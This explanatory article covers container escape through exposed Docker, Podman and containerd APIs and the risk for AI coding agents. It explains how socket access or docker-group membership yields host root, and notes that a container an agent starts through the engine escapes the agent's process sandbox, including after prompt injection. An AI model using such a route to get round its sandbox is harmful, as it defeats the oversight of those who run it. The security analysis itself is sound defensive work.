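# Container escape through exposed container-engine APIs, and why AI development environments are at risk

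## What is a container engine, and what does its control interface do?

A container engine, such as Docker Engine or Podman, is a program that creates, configures and stops containers. A container is a group of processes, or running programs, that share the kernel of their host, the physical or virtual machine they run on, but have a restricted view of its files, processes and network. Developers use containers to package a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on a laptop, a test server and a cloud machine.

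Other programs control the engine by sending requests through its application programming interface (API). The engine usually runs with full administrator rights on the host, so a program that can send it requests can use those rights for its own purposes, even from inside a container. A container escape occurs when a program inside a container gains access to host resources that the container's isolation should have blocked. An escape through the engine API requires no flaw in that isolation, because the engine is only carrying out requests that its interface allows. This matters for AI development because AI models now write code and run commands on machines where an engine is present.

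### The kernel, root and the isolation of a container

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory, disks and network connections, and programs must go through it to open files or start other programs. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page describes the traditional Unix scheme, in which a process with user ID 0, the ID of the administrator account named root, bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. Any other process undergoes the full checks, which depend on its user ID and the groups it belongs to.

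Processes in a container run on the same kernel as everything else on the host. McCune (2023) demonstrated this in *Container security fundamentals*, a series of articles for the monitoring company Datadog, by listing the processes on a Linux machine before and after starting a container running the web server NGINX. The second list contained several NGINX processes, as if the server had been installed directly on the machine. Without container tools, an administrator on the host could add files to a container's file system, stop the container by killing its main process, or read its environment variables, which often hold passwords or keys. A virtual machine, by contrast, runs its own kernel. The shared kernel isolates a container by restricting its processes, mostly through namespaces, control groups and capabilities.

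Namespaces determine which parts of the system a process can see. Each namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside it appear to have their own copy, according to the Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* page. Linux has eight types, and Docker creates five of them for a new container by default, according to McCune's *Container security fundamentals part 2* (2023). The mount namespace gives the container its own tree of files. The process ID namespace hides processes outside the container, and the network namespace provides separate network interfaces, addresses and ports. The other two isolate the machine's name and some of the channels processes use to exchange messages.

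The kernel uses control groups to measure and limit how much memory, processor time and other resources each group of processes uses, according to the Linux manual's *CGROUPS(7)* page. These limits stop a single container from exhausting the machine, but control groups play no part in keeping one container away from another's data, according to Docker's security documentation.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. One lets a program listen on network ports below 1024, another lets it load code into the running kernel, and another lets it set the system clock. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the Linux manual calls it "the new root". Docker starts containers with only a short list of capabilities, so a root process inside a container has much less power than one on the host.

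That reduction matters because a container's processes run as root unless the creator of its software chose another user. McCune's *An Introduction to Docker Security* shows a web server from a default container listed among the host's processes under the root account. A user namespace can map root inside the container to an ordinary user ID on the host. Docker has supported this feature since version 1.10 but leaves it off by default. The company also acknowledges that a container's default capabilities and file access may not fully isolate it, either alone or combined with a kernel flaw.

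Whoever creates a container can adjust all of these restrictions. They can add capabilities, let the container share the host's network or process list, or make a host file or directory visible inside it (a bind mount). These settings are part of the request that creates the container.

### From a command to a running container

According to Docker's product overview, Docker divides the work between a client and a server. The client is the command-line program `docker`, and the server is the engine itself, a program named `dockerd`. The engine is also called the Docker daemon, after the Unix term for a program that runs in the background. For example, a user might type a command to start a container from an Ubuntu Linux image and open a command prompt in it. An image is a read-only template with the files that a container starts with.

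The client turns the command and its options into an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website, and sends it to the engine API. A Docker blog post describes the next steps. The engine parses and validates the request and looks for the image on the local disk. If the image is missing, the engine downloads it from a registry, a server that stores images. The engine then passes the work to containerd, a second background program, which manages containers from creation to end. Containerd was once the core of Docker's own software. In March 2017 the company made it a separate project and donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Kubernetes, an orchestrator (software that starts and manages containers across many machines), now uses it too.

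Together, the engine and containerd give the new container a writable layer on top of the image's files, a network interface and an IP address. Containerd then starts a small helper process, the shim, which calls runc, containerd's default program for running containers, according to Docker's *Alternative container runtimes*. The project page of opencontainers' *runc* describes runc as a low-level tool used mostly by other container software. Runc reads a configuration file that names the program to start, the user ID it will have and the capabilities it will keep. It then makes the system calls (direct requests to the kernel) that create the namespaces and start the program inside them. The shim stays on as the parent of the container's processes. McCune explains that this lets administrators restart Docker Engine or containerd without restarting every container.

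The client does not make those system calls itself because creating a namespace in most cases requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, according to the Linux manual, and an ordinary user's programs lack that capability. User namespaces have been the exception since Linux 3.8. The engine has the capability because it runs as root, unless an administrator has set up rootless mode, in which the engine and its containers run as an ordinary user. An unprivileged client can therefore use a root engine to do things the kernel would not let the client do directly.

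The client only sends the request and then passes keyboard input and program output back and forth. It can run on a different machine from the engine, and the resulting process descends from the shim, not from the client. Other programs can take the place of `docker` as the client. When McCune placed a relay between the client and the engine, the traffic consisted of ordinary HTTP requests and responses, which any program could produce. Docker Compose, a tool for applications that consist of several containers, uses the same API, as do many other applications, according to Docker's introduction to the engine.

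### The local socket and the network port

By default, the engine listens for requests on a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on the same machine exchange data. On Linux, this socket is usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. Because it is a file, ordinary file permissions determine which programs can open it. It normally belongs to the root user and a group named `docker`, and its permissions allow only root and members of that group to read and write to it. Containerd has its own socket, usually `/run/containerd/containerd.sock`, which McCune lists as one possible starting point for an attacker.

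Docker adopted the Unix socket in version 0.5.2. Before that, the engine listened on a network port that accepted connections only from the same machine. This left it open to cross-site request forgery, in which a web page causes a visitor's browser to send requests to another address, in this case the engine's. A web page cannot make a browser connect to a Unix socket.

The socket's permissions are only as strict as the membership of the `docker` group. In its installation guide, Docker offers membership as a way to run the client without `sudo`, the usual command for acting as the administrator, but warns that it carries root-level privileges and gives every process in the user's login session access to the socket. A stricter variant keeps the user out of the group and requires a password to open a session with access. Fewer programs can then reach the socket, but Docker advises against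 relying on this variant to contain untrusted code, because malicious code running as the user can alter files that the user later runs from the privileged session.

McCune points out that, by default, the engine does not authorise individual requests once a program has opened the socket, so a monitoring tool that only needs to list containers has the same access as a tool that creates them. Plugins can add finer checks, but few installations use them.

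An administrator can also make the engine listen on a network port so that clients on other machines can connect. By convention, the port is 2375 for unencrypted connections and 2376 for connections with TLS, the encryption protocol that secure websites use. The engine can also use TLS to reject clients that lack a certificate issued by the administrator. An engine on port 2375 usually has no such check, so anyone who can reach the port can send it commands. Docker warns that without protection, a remote user who is not root may gain root access on the host.

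Docker's documentation is inconsistent about whether current versions still allow the unencrypted setup. The security page says that an engine configured this way fails at startup, but the page on remote access says that a future release will require an explicit opt-in. Administrators therefore have to check how their installed version behaves.

Remote users can also connect over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another machine. The client then uses the host's local socket, so the user needs both a valid login and permission to open the socket. McCune considers this probably easier to manage than TLS certificates, and more secure.

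### Docker Desktop's virtual machine

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS and Windows do not provide to ordinary programs. Docker Desktop, Docker's package for personal computers, therefore runs the engine and all Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, while the client runs directly on macOS or Windows. Docker designed the networking and file sharing so that users can work as if the containers ran directly on their computer, and many may not know that the virtual machine exists. Docker Desktop also uses a virtual machine on Linux, which Docker says is partly to keep the product consistent across platforms.

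With Docker Desktop, the containers' host is a virtual machine. A container that shares its host's network therefore shares the virtual machine's network, not the physical computer's, according to a reply in the Docker forum thread *Difference between Docker Desktop and Docker Engine*. Privileged containers start with most of their isolation switched off. According to Docker's *Platform FAQs*, they can access the inside of the virtual machine and the engine, but the virtual machine still separates them from the physical computer.

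Shared folders are a deliberate exception to that separation, allowing developers to use containers to work on code stored on the Mac or Windows disk. According to Docker, a container can access such a file only if the Docker Desktop settings share it and a bind mount makes it visible in the container. A file server outside the virtual machine reads and writes the files under the account of the person who runs Docker Desktop, so root inside a container cannot open files that only the computer's administrator may read. It can open whatever that person can open within the shared folders, which may include saved passwords and access keys if a home directory is shared.

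### Terms from AI development

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a task. The commands run under a user account, often that of the developer who started the agent. If that developer belongs to the `docker` group and nothing else restricts the agent, its commands can open the engine socket too.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts in material an AI model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be in a source file comment or on a web page, and a coding agent that follows it may run commands its user never wanted.

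A process sandbox is a set of operating-system rules that restrict which files and network addresses a program and its child processes can use. Developers put one around a coding agent to limit the damage from mistakes and prompt injection. The rules do not apply to a container that the agent starts through the engine API, because the container's processes are children of the shim, which runs outside the sandbox.

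## Why does access to the engine's API amount to control of the host?

Three features of a standard Docker installation together give anyone with access to the engine's API control of the host. The engine runs as root unless an administrator has chosen rootless mode. A request to create a container can include a bind mount of any host directory, including the root directory, `/`, which contains every other file on the machine. By default, the engine accepts any request from a program that can open its socket, without checking whether that program could have opened the mounted files itself.

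An ordinary user's program can therefore request a container that includes the host's whole file system and runs its main process as root. Once the engine creates the container, the program can work on the host's files through it. Docker acknowledges that such a container can change the host's file system without any restriction. Those files include the list of user accounts, the programs that root runs and the settings that determine what starts at boot, so anyone who can rewrite them can run code as root on the host.

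Docker concludes that administrators should let only trusted users control the engine. It treats file sharing as a normal feature and notes that virtual machine software also lets an administrator share the host's root file system with a virtual machine. However, a program inside a virtual machine does not normally choose which host directories the machine can see, whereas a program with access to the engine socket can choose them for any container it creates.

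The maintainers of containerd, which Docker Engine uses to run containers, take the same position more bluntly. Their threat model describes access to containerd's socket as equivalent to root. Under their guide to handling security reports, they generally close reports of attacks that require this access, because they do not count them as vulnerabilities. They consider it intended behaviour that an authorised client can write any file on the host, since the same client could already create a privileged container.

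### The same container with and without the socket

Suppose a team runs an untrusted program in a tightly restricted container. The program runs as root inside the container but has no Linux capabilities. The container has a read-only file system and no network access, and control groups limit its memory and processor time.

The host's engine socket is not in the container's file tree. Programs can connect to this type of socket only through the file system, according to *ABSTRACT SHIMMER (CVE-2020-15257)* (2020), an account of a containerd flaw by the security company NCC Group. A container with its own root directory therefore normally cannot reach the socket, and a program inside it would need a flaw in the kernel or the container software to get out.

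The team then adds a bind mount that makes the socket visible in the container, perhaps because the program needs to list other containers. Every other setting stays the same. But the program can now use the engine to start a second container that runs as root and has the host's root directory mounted inside it. Through that container, the program can read and change every file on the host.

Most of the original protections have no effect on this route:

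- **File isolation.** The mount namespace still hides the host's files from the restricted container, but the request determines which files the new container sees. The read-only file system does not help either, because sending a message through a socket does not change a file.
- **Process isolation.** The restricted container still cannot see the host's processes. The request can let the new container share the host's process list.
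- **Network isolation.** The program reaches the socket through the file system, so it needs no network. The new container can have a network connection, or share the host's.
- **Capabilities.** A root process needs no capabilities to open a socket that root owns. The developer knrdl, in *docker-socket-protector*, gives a sample setup for a program that filters engine requests. Its container has no capabilities and a read-only file system, yet it does its whole job through the engine socket. The new container starts with Docker's default capabilities, or with more if the request asks for them.
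- **Resource limits.** Control groups still limit what the restricted container consumes. The request sets the limits for the new container, if any.

The program's user ID can still matter, because connecting to a socket requires write permission on it, according to Debian's copy of the Linux manual. A program running as an ordinary user inside the container normally lacks that permission unless it also belongs to the right group. A user namespace can also deny the permission to root in the container. But once a program has connected, its user ID no longer matters, because the request specifies the user for the new container.

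SELinux, a set of extra access rules that some Linux systems enforce, can also block the connection. But Podman's instructions for using its socket from inside a container include switching off SELinux's separation for that container. Such barriers offer less protection in practice because a team that mounts the socket on purpose wants its tool to connect, and will probably remove any barrier that prevents this.

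### Why membership of the docker group is close to root access

The same applies to a program running directly on the host. Any member of the `docker` group can open the socket and request a container with the host's root directory mounted inside it. Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.7.0 L1 Docker Linux.audit*, a file for checking machines against a widely used security benchmark, gives this as the reason to remove untrusted users from the group.

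Membership is not quite the same as being root, because a member's programs keep their ordinary user ID and the kernel still denies them direct access to protected files. That helps against accidents, such as a mistyped command that would delete system files, but it does not stop a program that deliberately uses the engine to reach those files.

Using the engine through group membership also leaves less of a record than using `sudo`, which can ask for a password and log each command. The containerd guidelines for operators warn that access to its socket bypasses `sudo` auditing. The containerd engine does not keep detailed logs linking API requests to individual users, and its maintainers point out that an attacker with this access could alter the host's logs anyway.

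Removing a user from the group does not immediately end all of their access to the socket. Docker warns that existing processes keep their group membership, so the user has to sign out completely. Background programs that started with access keep it until they exit.

Developers treat the power of the engine's API as normal behaviour and unintended access to it as a vulnerability, as an early Docker flaw illustrates. Docker 1.0.0 created its socket with permissions that let every user on the machine read and write to it. The vulnerability record, CVE-2014-3499, which AMD reproduces in a list of flaws affecting a Docker package, describes this as a way for local users to gain privileges. The record treats the socket's permissions as the defect, not the power of the API behind it.

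### Why a read-only mount does not make the API read-only

Some programs only need information from the engine. Traefik, for example, directs web traffic to containers and decides where to send it by reading their labels, which are short pieces of text attached to each container. Its documentation warns that an attacker who takes over Traefik might gain access to the host. Administrators sometimes try to reduce this risk by mounting the socket read-only.

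The blogger amf3 tested a read-only bind mount of an ordinary Unix socket, without Docker software. The mount gave the socket a second path, and a client successfully sent a message through it. The read-only setting prevented the client from deleting the socket or changing its metadata, such as its permissions. It protects the socket's entry in the file system but does not affect the messages that pass through the socket.

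According to amf3, a program can still connect to a socket on a read-only file system because programs use different system calls for sockets and files. The Linux kernel's source code points to a more basic reason. On a read-only file system, the kernel refuses write access to regular files, directories and symbolic links (files that point to other files). This check does not apply to sockets, so a program can get the write permission it needs to connect.

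Published advice differs on whether mounting the socket read-only helps. Y-Security's *Docker Security Cheat Sheet* says a read-only mount makes an attack harder but doesn't solve the problem. Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them*, which describes an automated compliance check, says a read-only mount still allows every API call, so the check fails it. The blogger's test supports Datadog, since the setting blocked nothing that an attacker would need in order to send requests.

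Restricting the API itself to requests for information would not make it harmless either. With only HTTP GET requests, which normally retrieve information without changing anything, amf3 listed the running containers and copied a directory of security certificates out of one of them. The engine also cannot let a program read a container's labels without exposing the container's environment variables and any passwords in them.

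### Is the engine a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program induced to misuse its high authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates the problem with an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

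Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to use. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

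Hardy preferred a system built on capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. They are unrelated to the Linux permissions of the same name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler. GNU's short definition, *confused deputy*, says the problem can result from separating how a program names something from its permission to use it.

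When a client asks the engine API for a bind mount, the request contains only the directory's name, and the kernel checks the engine's permissions, not the client's. A user who cannot open a file can therefore get the engine to open it.

The comparison with the confused deputy fails in another respect. In a 2022 message to a W3C mailing list, Alan Karp described the classic case as a call with two arguments, one that should use the user's permissions and one that should use the deputy's. The engine, by contrast, does not apply the client's own file permissions to any part of a request. Tymshare never intended its compiler to overwrite billing records for a customer, but Docker designed its engine to mount any directory an accepted client names. The engine in effect treats every program that can open its socket as an administrator, so the mistake lies in giving an untrusted program that access.

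Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence protected data. Whether the engine meets that requirement depends on whether its clients count as trusted, and Docker's design assumes they do.

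The term fits better when another program stands between an untrusted person and the engine. Docker gives the example of a web server that creates containers for its visitors. If the server does not check its input, a visitor could make it request a container with dangerous settings. The server has access to the socket that the visitor lacks, much as Tymshare's compiler had access to the billing file. A coding agent with socket access is in a similar position if it follows a prompt injection.

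A container image can also turn the engine into a confused deputy. Containerd's maintainers expect it to follow the settings that a trusted client chooses but to treat an image's contents as untrusted, because an attacker may have written them. In CVE-2022-23648, containerd unsafely handled the storage volumes declared in an image's configuration. The maintainers class such flaws as vulnerabilities because the image can give an attacker access that the client never requested.

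### Escapes that need a software bug

Other container escapes depend on a flaw that lets a process bypass a restriction the container's settings should have enforced. In 2019, researchers disclosed CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker. The flaw let a malicious container overwrite the host's copy of runc, which then ran the attacker's code as root. Docker fixed it in version 18.09.2, according to SecureFlag's *Securing the Docker Ecosystem* (2020).

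The kernel can have such flaws too. Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was an error in Linux's memory management that let ordinary users change files they only had permission to read. The *Docker Security Cheat Sheet* uses it as an example of how a kernel flaw can defeat a well-isolated container.

Container escapes that exploit a software flaw work only on hosts that haven't been updated to fix it, and restrictions on the container may block them. Someone with access to the engine API needs no such flaw and can take over a fully updated host. No patch can remove this power without also removing features that Docker's users rely on.

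Software flaws still matter on machines where no container can reach the engine. Containerd's threat model lists one runc escape from 2024 and three from 2025. The maintainers rate such flaws critical in severity and medium in likelihood. Exploiting them is complex, but attack code tends to work reliably once published.

A bug can also expose a control interface that containers should not be able to reach. In 2020, NCC Group reported such a bug involving the sockets that containerd used to control its shims. These were abstract sockets, which have no file and belong to a network namespace, so a container that shared the host's network could reach them without a bind mount. Containerd's maintainers accept responsibility for keeping containers away from such sockets, but not for limiting what an authorised client does with them.

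Flaws in how the engine handles requests can give its root privileges to someone without access to the API. The security feed CraftedSignal describes a 2026 example, CVE-2026-41567, which affected Docker up to version 28.5.2. When a user uploaded a compressed archive into a container, the engine could run a decompression program from the container's own files. A malicious image could supply that program and so run code as root on the host.

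### Rootless mode and Docker Desktop

In rootless mode, access to the engine's API gives an attacker the rights of the user who runs the engine, not those of root. The attacker can still read and change that user's files. On a developer's computer, these may include source code, saved passwords and the keys to cloud services.

Quarkslab's *why is exposing the docker socket a really bad idea* warns about root access only for Linux, because Docker Desktop manages containers differently on Windows and macOS. On those systems, an attacker with access to the engine API can control Docker Desktop's virtual machine and every container in it, but does not automatically control the physical computer.

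Shared folders weaken this protection, because the attacker can request a container that mounts any of them and changes the files inside. These may include scripts that the developer later runs outside the virtual machine. The protection also depends on containers being unable to reach the engine without permission. According to Docker's security announcements, they could do so until Docker fixed CVE-2025-9074 in August 2025.

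### Podman, containerd and Kubernetes

Podman's API gives its clients similar power. According to Podman's documentation, anyone with access to the API can run any code as the user who runs the service, and Podman cannot limit or audit this access. The service runs as root for the system-wide socket and as an ordinary user for a rootless one. The API also accepts requests in Docker's format, so tools written for Docker can use it.

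On many Linux systems, systemd, the program that manages background services, can listen on Podman's API socket and start the API service when a client connects. By default, the service stops after five seconds without requests. An administrator who checks only the list of running processes may therefore miss an API that is ready for use.

Containerd's socket provides another way to create containers on a machine that runs Docker. Requests sent to it bypass Docker Engine, so any checks an administrator has added to Docker's API do not apply. Under containerd's guidelines, operators should never mount the socket in an unprivileged container. The maintainers also consider access to a shim's socket, or to the socket for one type of containerd plugin, equivalent to root access.

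Kubernetes differs because it can check each request against the permissions of the user or program that sent it, so access to its API does not automatically give control of a machine. However, permission to create workloads indirectly gives other access. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called Pods and divides a cluster, the set of machines it manages, into namespaces (different from Linux namespaces). According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a user who can create Pods in a namespace can also reach the passwords and keys stored there, because a Pod can mount them. The Pod can also run under any of the namespace's service accounts, the identities that programs use, and gain that account's permissions.

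A user who can run a privileged Pod can gain access to the node, the machine the Pod runs on. On each node, a program called the kubelet sends the Pod's settings to the container software. If that software is containerd, it follows the settings exactly, even when they include a writable mount of the node's entire file system. Containerd's maintainers leave it to Kubernetes to reject such a Pod before the request reaches the node.

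## How does the API come within reach of processes that should not have it?

A standard installation keeps the engine socket out of containers and away from ordinary users. When an untrusted program can reach the API anyway, it is usually because someone deliberately gave a tool access. In other cases, a default setting or a software flaw opened a route the machine's owner did not know about.

### Why ordinary tools ask for the socket

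Tools use the engine socket when their work depends on other containers. Traefik, for example, is a reverse proxy, a program that passes incoming web requests to the right server. Containers often get new network addresses when an administrator replaces them, so Traefik gets the current addresses from the engine instead of using a fixed list that would soon be out of date.

Giving Traefik the socket carries added risk because a reverse proxy is often the only program on a machine that accepts connections from the internet, so anyone online can try to exploit a flaw in it.

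A management panel uses much more of the API. The widely used Portainer panel gives administrators a web page for creating, inspecting and stopping containers. It usually runs in a container with the socket mounted, and it would lose most of its functions if it were limited to read-only requests. Its login page therefore protects the host as well as the containers, because an attacker who steals a Portainer administrator's password may be able to gain root access to the host without the root password.

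Test libraries such as Testcontainers start a real database or other service in a fresh container for a test run and remove it afterwards. On a laptop, the test program uses the developer's access to the engine's socket. On a build server, the tests often run inside a container, so the team has to mount the socket there or supply another engine. Any third-party package the tests load gets the same access as the tests.

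Build servers run scripts, called jobs, that compile, test and package a project after each change. A job that packages the project as a container image usually needs an engine to build it. Some packaging tools mount the socket themselves. One example in Docker's release notes is Paketo, a set of tools that turn source code into images. The notes describe a change that lets them work with Docker Desktop's stricter isolation mode. Some AI tools request the socket for similar reasons.

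### Sharing the host's engine or running a second one

GitLab is a platform for storing code and running build jobs. A program called GitLab Runner carries out the jobs, often in a new container each time. GitLab has documented two ways to give a job access to a container engine. The administrator can mount the host's engine socket in the job's container, or run a second engine in a separate container.

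A job with the socket mounted can control the host. In December 2021, jafarakhondali reported this to GitLab through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws to companies (*Installing Gitlab runner with Docker-In-Docker allows root access*, 2021). According to the report, an administrator who followed GitLab's official instructions gave every user of the build system root access to the runner's server.

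If a server gives its jobs access to the API, every developer who can change the file that defines a project's jobs normally has access too. Anyone who writes a package that a job installs has indirect access, because the package's installation scripts run inside the job. If the server runs jobs for several projects, a job from one project can also read another project's source code and passwords.

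Sharing an engine causes practical problems as well. The containers that a job starts run beside the job's own container, and they can stay on the host if the job fails before removing them. Two jobs that choose the same container name or host port will conflict. When a job requests a bind mount, the engine looks for the directory on the host, where it may not exist or may hold something else. The main practical benefit of sharing is speed, because jobs can reuse images the engine has already downloaded.

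In a setup called Docker-in-Docker, a second, nested engine can give each job its own images and containers, so a job that deletes every container it can access deletes only its own. The job's client connects to the nested engine over a network. GitLab's *Use Docker-in-Docker* describes a setup in which the client and engine share a directory of TLS certificates for this connection. A new nested engine starts without images, so it has to download them again unless the team sets up a cache.

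The greater drawback is that the nested engine needs a privileged container. An engine has to create namespaces, mount file systems and change network rules, and Docker's default restrictions stop programs in containers from doing this. GitLab's *Use Docker to build Docker images* states that Docker-in-Docker always requires privileged mode. Its sample setup also runs the job's own commands in a privileged container. Root in a privileged container has every Linux capability and can open the host's devices, including its disks. A hostile job can therefore reach the host's files without using the host's engine.

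Some users have given Docker-in-Docker's need for privileged mode as a reason to share the host's socket instead. *Consider binding to Docker socket rather than Docker-in-Docker*, a proposal in GitLab's issue tracker, argues that a shared socket makes privileged mode unnecessary and links to a 2015 article that advises against nested engines in build systems. But avoiding privileged mode this way adds little protection, because a job with access to the host's socket can have the engine start a privileged container.

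Neither setup can safely contain a hostile job on a machine that holds anything valuable. Nesting does keep well-behaved jobs from interfering with each other, which may justify its slower start. To contain a hostile job, a team needs another boundary around the whole setup, such as a virtual machine that it deletes after each job.

"Docker-in-Docker" usually means a nested engine, but the 2021 report to GitLab and Docker's release notes for Docker Desktop 4.30 use it for a shared socket. An administrator who reads that a tool uses Docker-in-Docker still has to check its settings to see which setup it has.

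### How often public configurations mount the socket

Users may mount the socket without deliberately choosing to, by copying the setting from a tool's installation instructions. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (Marin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined this risk for serverless components, which are pieces of code that a cloud company runs on demand. Docker Hub, a public registry, lets contributors publish a command for running their image. A malicious contributor can put dangerous settings in that command and rely on users to copy it.

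The researchers collected 2,758 serverless components from five public repositories, including 1,374 from Docker Hub, and searched the Docker Hub commands for risky settings. They report one command that mounts the engine socket. This is little evidence of how common the practice is among tools such as Traefik and Portainer, because serverless components rarely have a reason to manage containers.

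Rahman and Shamim studied 2,039 Kubernetes manifests, the files that specify which containers to run and with what settings. Mounting the Docker socket is one of their 11 categories of security misconfiguration, along with running privileged containers and sharing the host's network. They reported ten misconfigurations to the manifests' developers, who agreed to fix six.

That study shows that socket mounts occur in published open-source projects. However, a sample of Kubernetes manifests leaves out the Docker Compose files and single commands that people often use to install management panels and proxies. Neither study can therefore show how common socket mounts are in container setups in general. Even a complete count would mix mistakes with deliberate choices, because some tools need access to the engine to work.

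### Docker 0.5.2 and the local network port

Before version 0.5.2, released in 2013, Docker used a local network port, which was safe only if every program on the computer acted for someone allowed to control the engine.

Cross-site request forgery breaks that assumption, because a browser runs on the user's computer but follows instructions in web pages written by strangers. A local port also has no owner or file permissions, so any user's programs on a shared computer can connect to it. The move to a Unix socket dealt with both problems if the socket's permissions were correct.

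Administrators can still open a network port for remote clients, and many have left one open to the whole internet, where attackers look for such ports. Docker warns that even if a firewall blocks other machines, containers on the same host may still be able to connect to the port and gain higher privileges.

By default, Docker attaches containers to a virtual network inside the host, which its documentation compares to physical machines plugged into the same switch. A container's request to the host comes from inside this network, so a firewall rule that blocks outside traffic does not stop it. Docker therefore considers TLS certificates mandatory for an API on a network port, even behind a firewall.

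### Web pages that reached developers' engines

Docker for Windows, a forerunner of Docker Desktop, again exposed the API on a local port without authentication. *Well, That Escalated Quickly!* (Cherny and Dulce, 2017) showed that a web page could use this port to take control of a developer's engine. Cherny and Dulce worked for Aqua Security, a container security company whose researchers presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in July 2017.

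Docker for Windows ran the engine in a Linux virtual machine, but this gave no protection against malicious web pages. The Docker client connected to a port on the Windows side, and the developer's browser could reach the same port. Docker's documentation, however, described attacks by web pages as a danger for people who ran Docker on their own computer outside a virtual machine.

Browsers do limit such requests through the same-origin policy. Two addresses have the same origin if their host name, protocol and port all match. A page can send only certain simple requests to a different origin, and it cannot read the replies. Cherny and Dulce searched the engine's API for operations a page could still trigger. Many of these operations only retrieved information, which is of little use to a page that cannot read the reply.

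Some of the permitted operations worked even if the sender could not read the reply. One was building an image, during which the engine can run commands in a temporary container. If a developer opened a malicious web page, an attacker could therefore run code inside the virtual machine.

At this stage, the temporary container was not privileged, and the page still could not use most of the API. The researchers got around these limits by abusing how Windows looks up the names of other machines on a local network. False replies to these lookups made the browser treat the attacker's page and the engine as the same origin. The page could then send any request to the engine, which amounted to root access to the virtual machine.

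Cherny and Dulce also described how an attacker could keep control after the computer restarted. The attacker's code stayed inside the virtual machine, where security software running on Windows would have great difficulty detecting it.

They considered developers attractive targets because many have administrator rights on their computers and access to source code, test databases and sometimes the systems customers use. Test databases may contain copies of real data. Developers' normal work can also look malicious to security software, so a company may loosen or switch off monitoring on their machines. An attacker who controls a developer's engine can also tamper with the images built there, which may spread malicious code to the servers that run them.

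eWEEK's *Aqua Security Reveals Developer Security Risks With Docker Containers* reported that Docker had fixed the flaws in version 17.05, released at the end of May 2017. According to eWEEK, they affected the Mac product too, although the researchers' white paper covers only Windows. Cherny and Dulce warned that the port might remain open on many computers because other tools used it. Developers also opened it for convenience, for example to use the Docker client from the Linux command line available in Windows. They noted that Docker for Windows did not yet seem to support TLS, the usual way to protect the port.

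The insecure default was based on the assumption that only the developer's own tools would send requests to a port on the developer's computer. Docker had abandoned that assumption for its Linux engine four years earlier. Cherny and Dulce did not know why it returned, but suggested that Docker may have paid less attention to a product meant for development or left the port open so that other tools would work.

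### Containerd's internal sockets

CVE-2020-15257 is a flaw that NCC Group found in the abstract sockets of containerd's shims. File permissions could not protect these sockets, so each shim accepted connections only from processes with its own user ID, normally 0 (root). *Technical Advisory* (Dileo, 2020), NCC Group's account of the flaw, explains why this check failed. Most container platforms do not use user namespaces, so a root process in a container also has user ID 0 on the host. Docker removes most of that process's capabilities, but the shim checked only the user ID.

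In a container that shared the host's network, such a process could therefore connect to the shims. It could then read and write files on the host, run commands as root and start new containers.

Administrators share the host's network with containers for reasons such as monitoring traffic or improving network speed. They knew that this gave up network isolation, but because of the flaw it could also give up control of the host, even though nobody had mounted a socket. The shim wrongly treated any process that had user ID 0 and could reach its socket as a trusted part of the host.

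NCC Group reported this problem to the containerd project on 3 June 2020 and supplied exploit code. On 15 June, the project declined to classify it as a security flaw and said it would not add the planned fix to versions already in use, though it later reconsidered whether to add the fix. In September, with the fix still unfinished, NCC Group announced that it planned to publish its findings. In a call on 6 October, the two sides agreed to treat the problem as a vulnerability and fix all supported versions.

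A reliable check was hard to find. A shim could have refused connections from processes in its own container, but Dileo points out that an attacker could then have connected to a different container's shim. The project also considered requiring clients to present a secret, but NCC Group objected that an attacker might guess it by measuring how long the shim took to respond. Dileo recommended replacing abstract sockets with sockets that have a file path, or with connected pairs of sockets that have no address.

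The containerd project released its fixes on 30 November 2020 in versions 1.3.9 and 1.4.3. Samuel Karp warned in a notice to a security mailing list, *CVE-2020-15257* (2020), that containers started before the update would remain vulnerable until administrators stopped and restarted them, because the update left their old shims running.

Assessments of the flaw's severity differed. Dileo rated the risk as high because the flaw gave full root access to the host from a common type of container. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-15257* (2020) lists a severity score of 5.2 out of 10, or medium. Karp stressed that systems were vulnerable only if untrusted users could run containers as root on the host's network. A medium score is therefore of limited use, because the flaw had no effect on many machines but gave complete control of others. The maintainers strongly advised against sharing any of the host's namespaces,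 since this increases a container's privileges regardless of which software runs it.

### Docker Desktop's internal network

Docker Desktop's virtual machine is meant to keep an attacker who escapes a container from reaching the physical computer. In April 2024, Docker fixed a flaw in this barrier (CVE-2024-6222). An attacker who had escaped a container and taken control of the virtual machine could reach the computer by sending messages meant for Docker Desktop's extensions and dashboard.

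The following year, researchers found that Linux containers in Docker Desktop were easy to escape. According to CIRCL's *Docker Desktop allows unauthenticated access to Docker Engine API from containers* (2025), which combines the official record of CVE-2025-9074 with information from other security databases, any such container could connect to the engine API, which listened on port 2375 of Docker Desktop's internal network and required no authentication. A container could use the API to create and control other containers and manage images.

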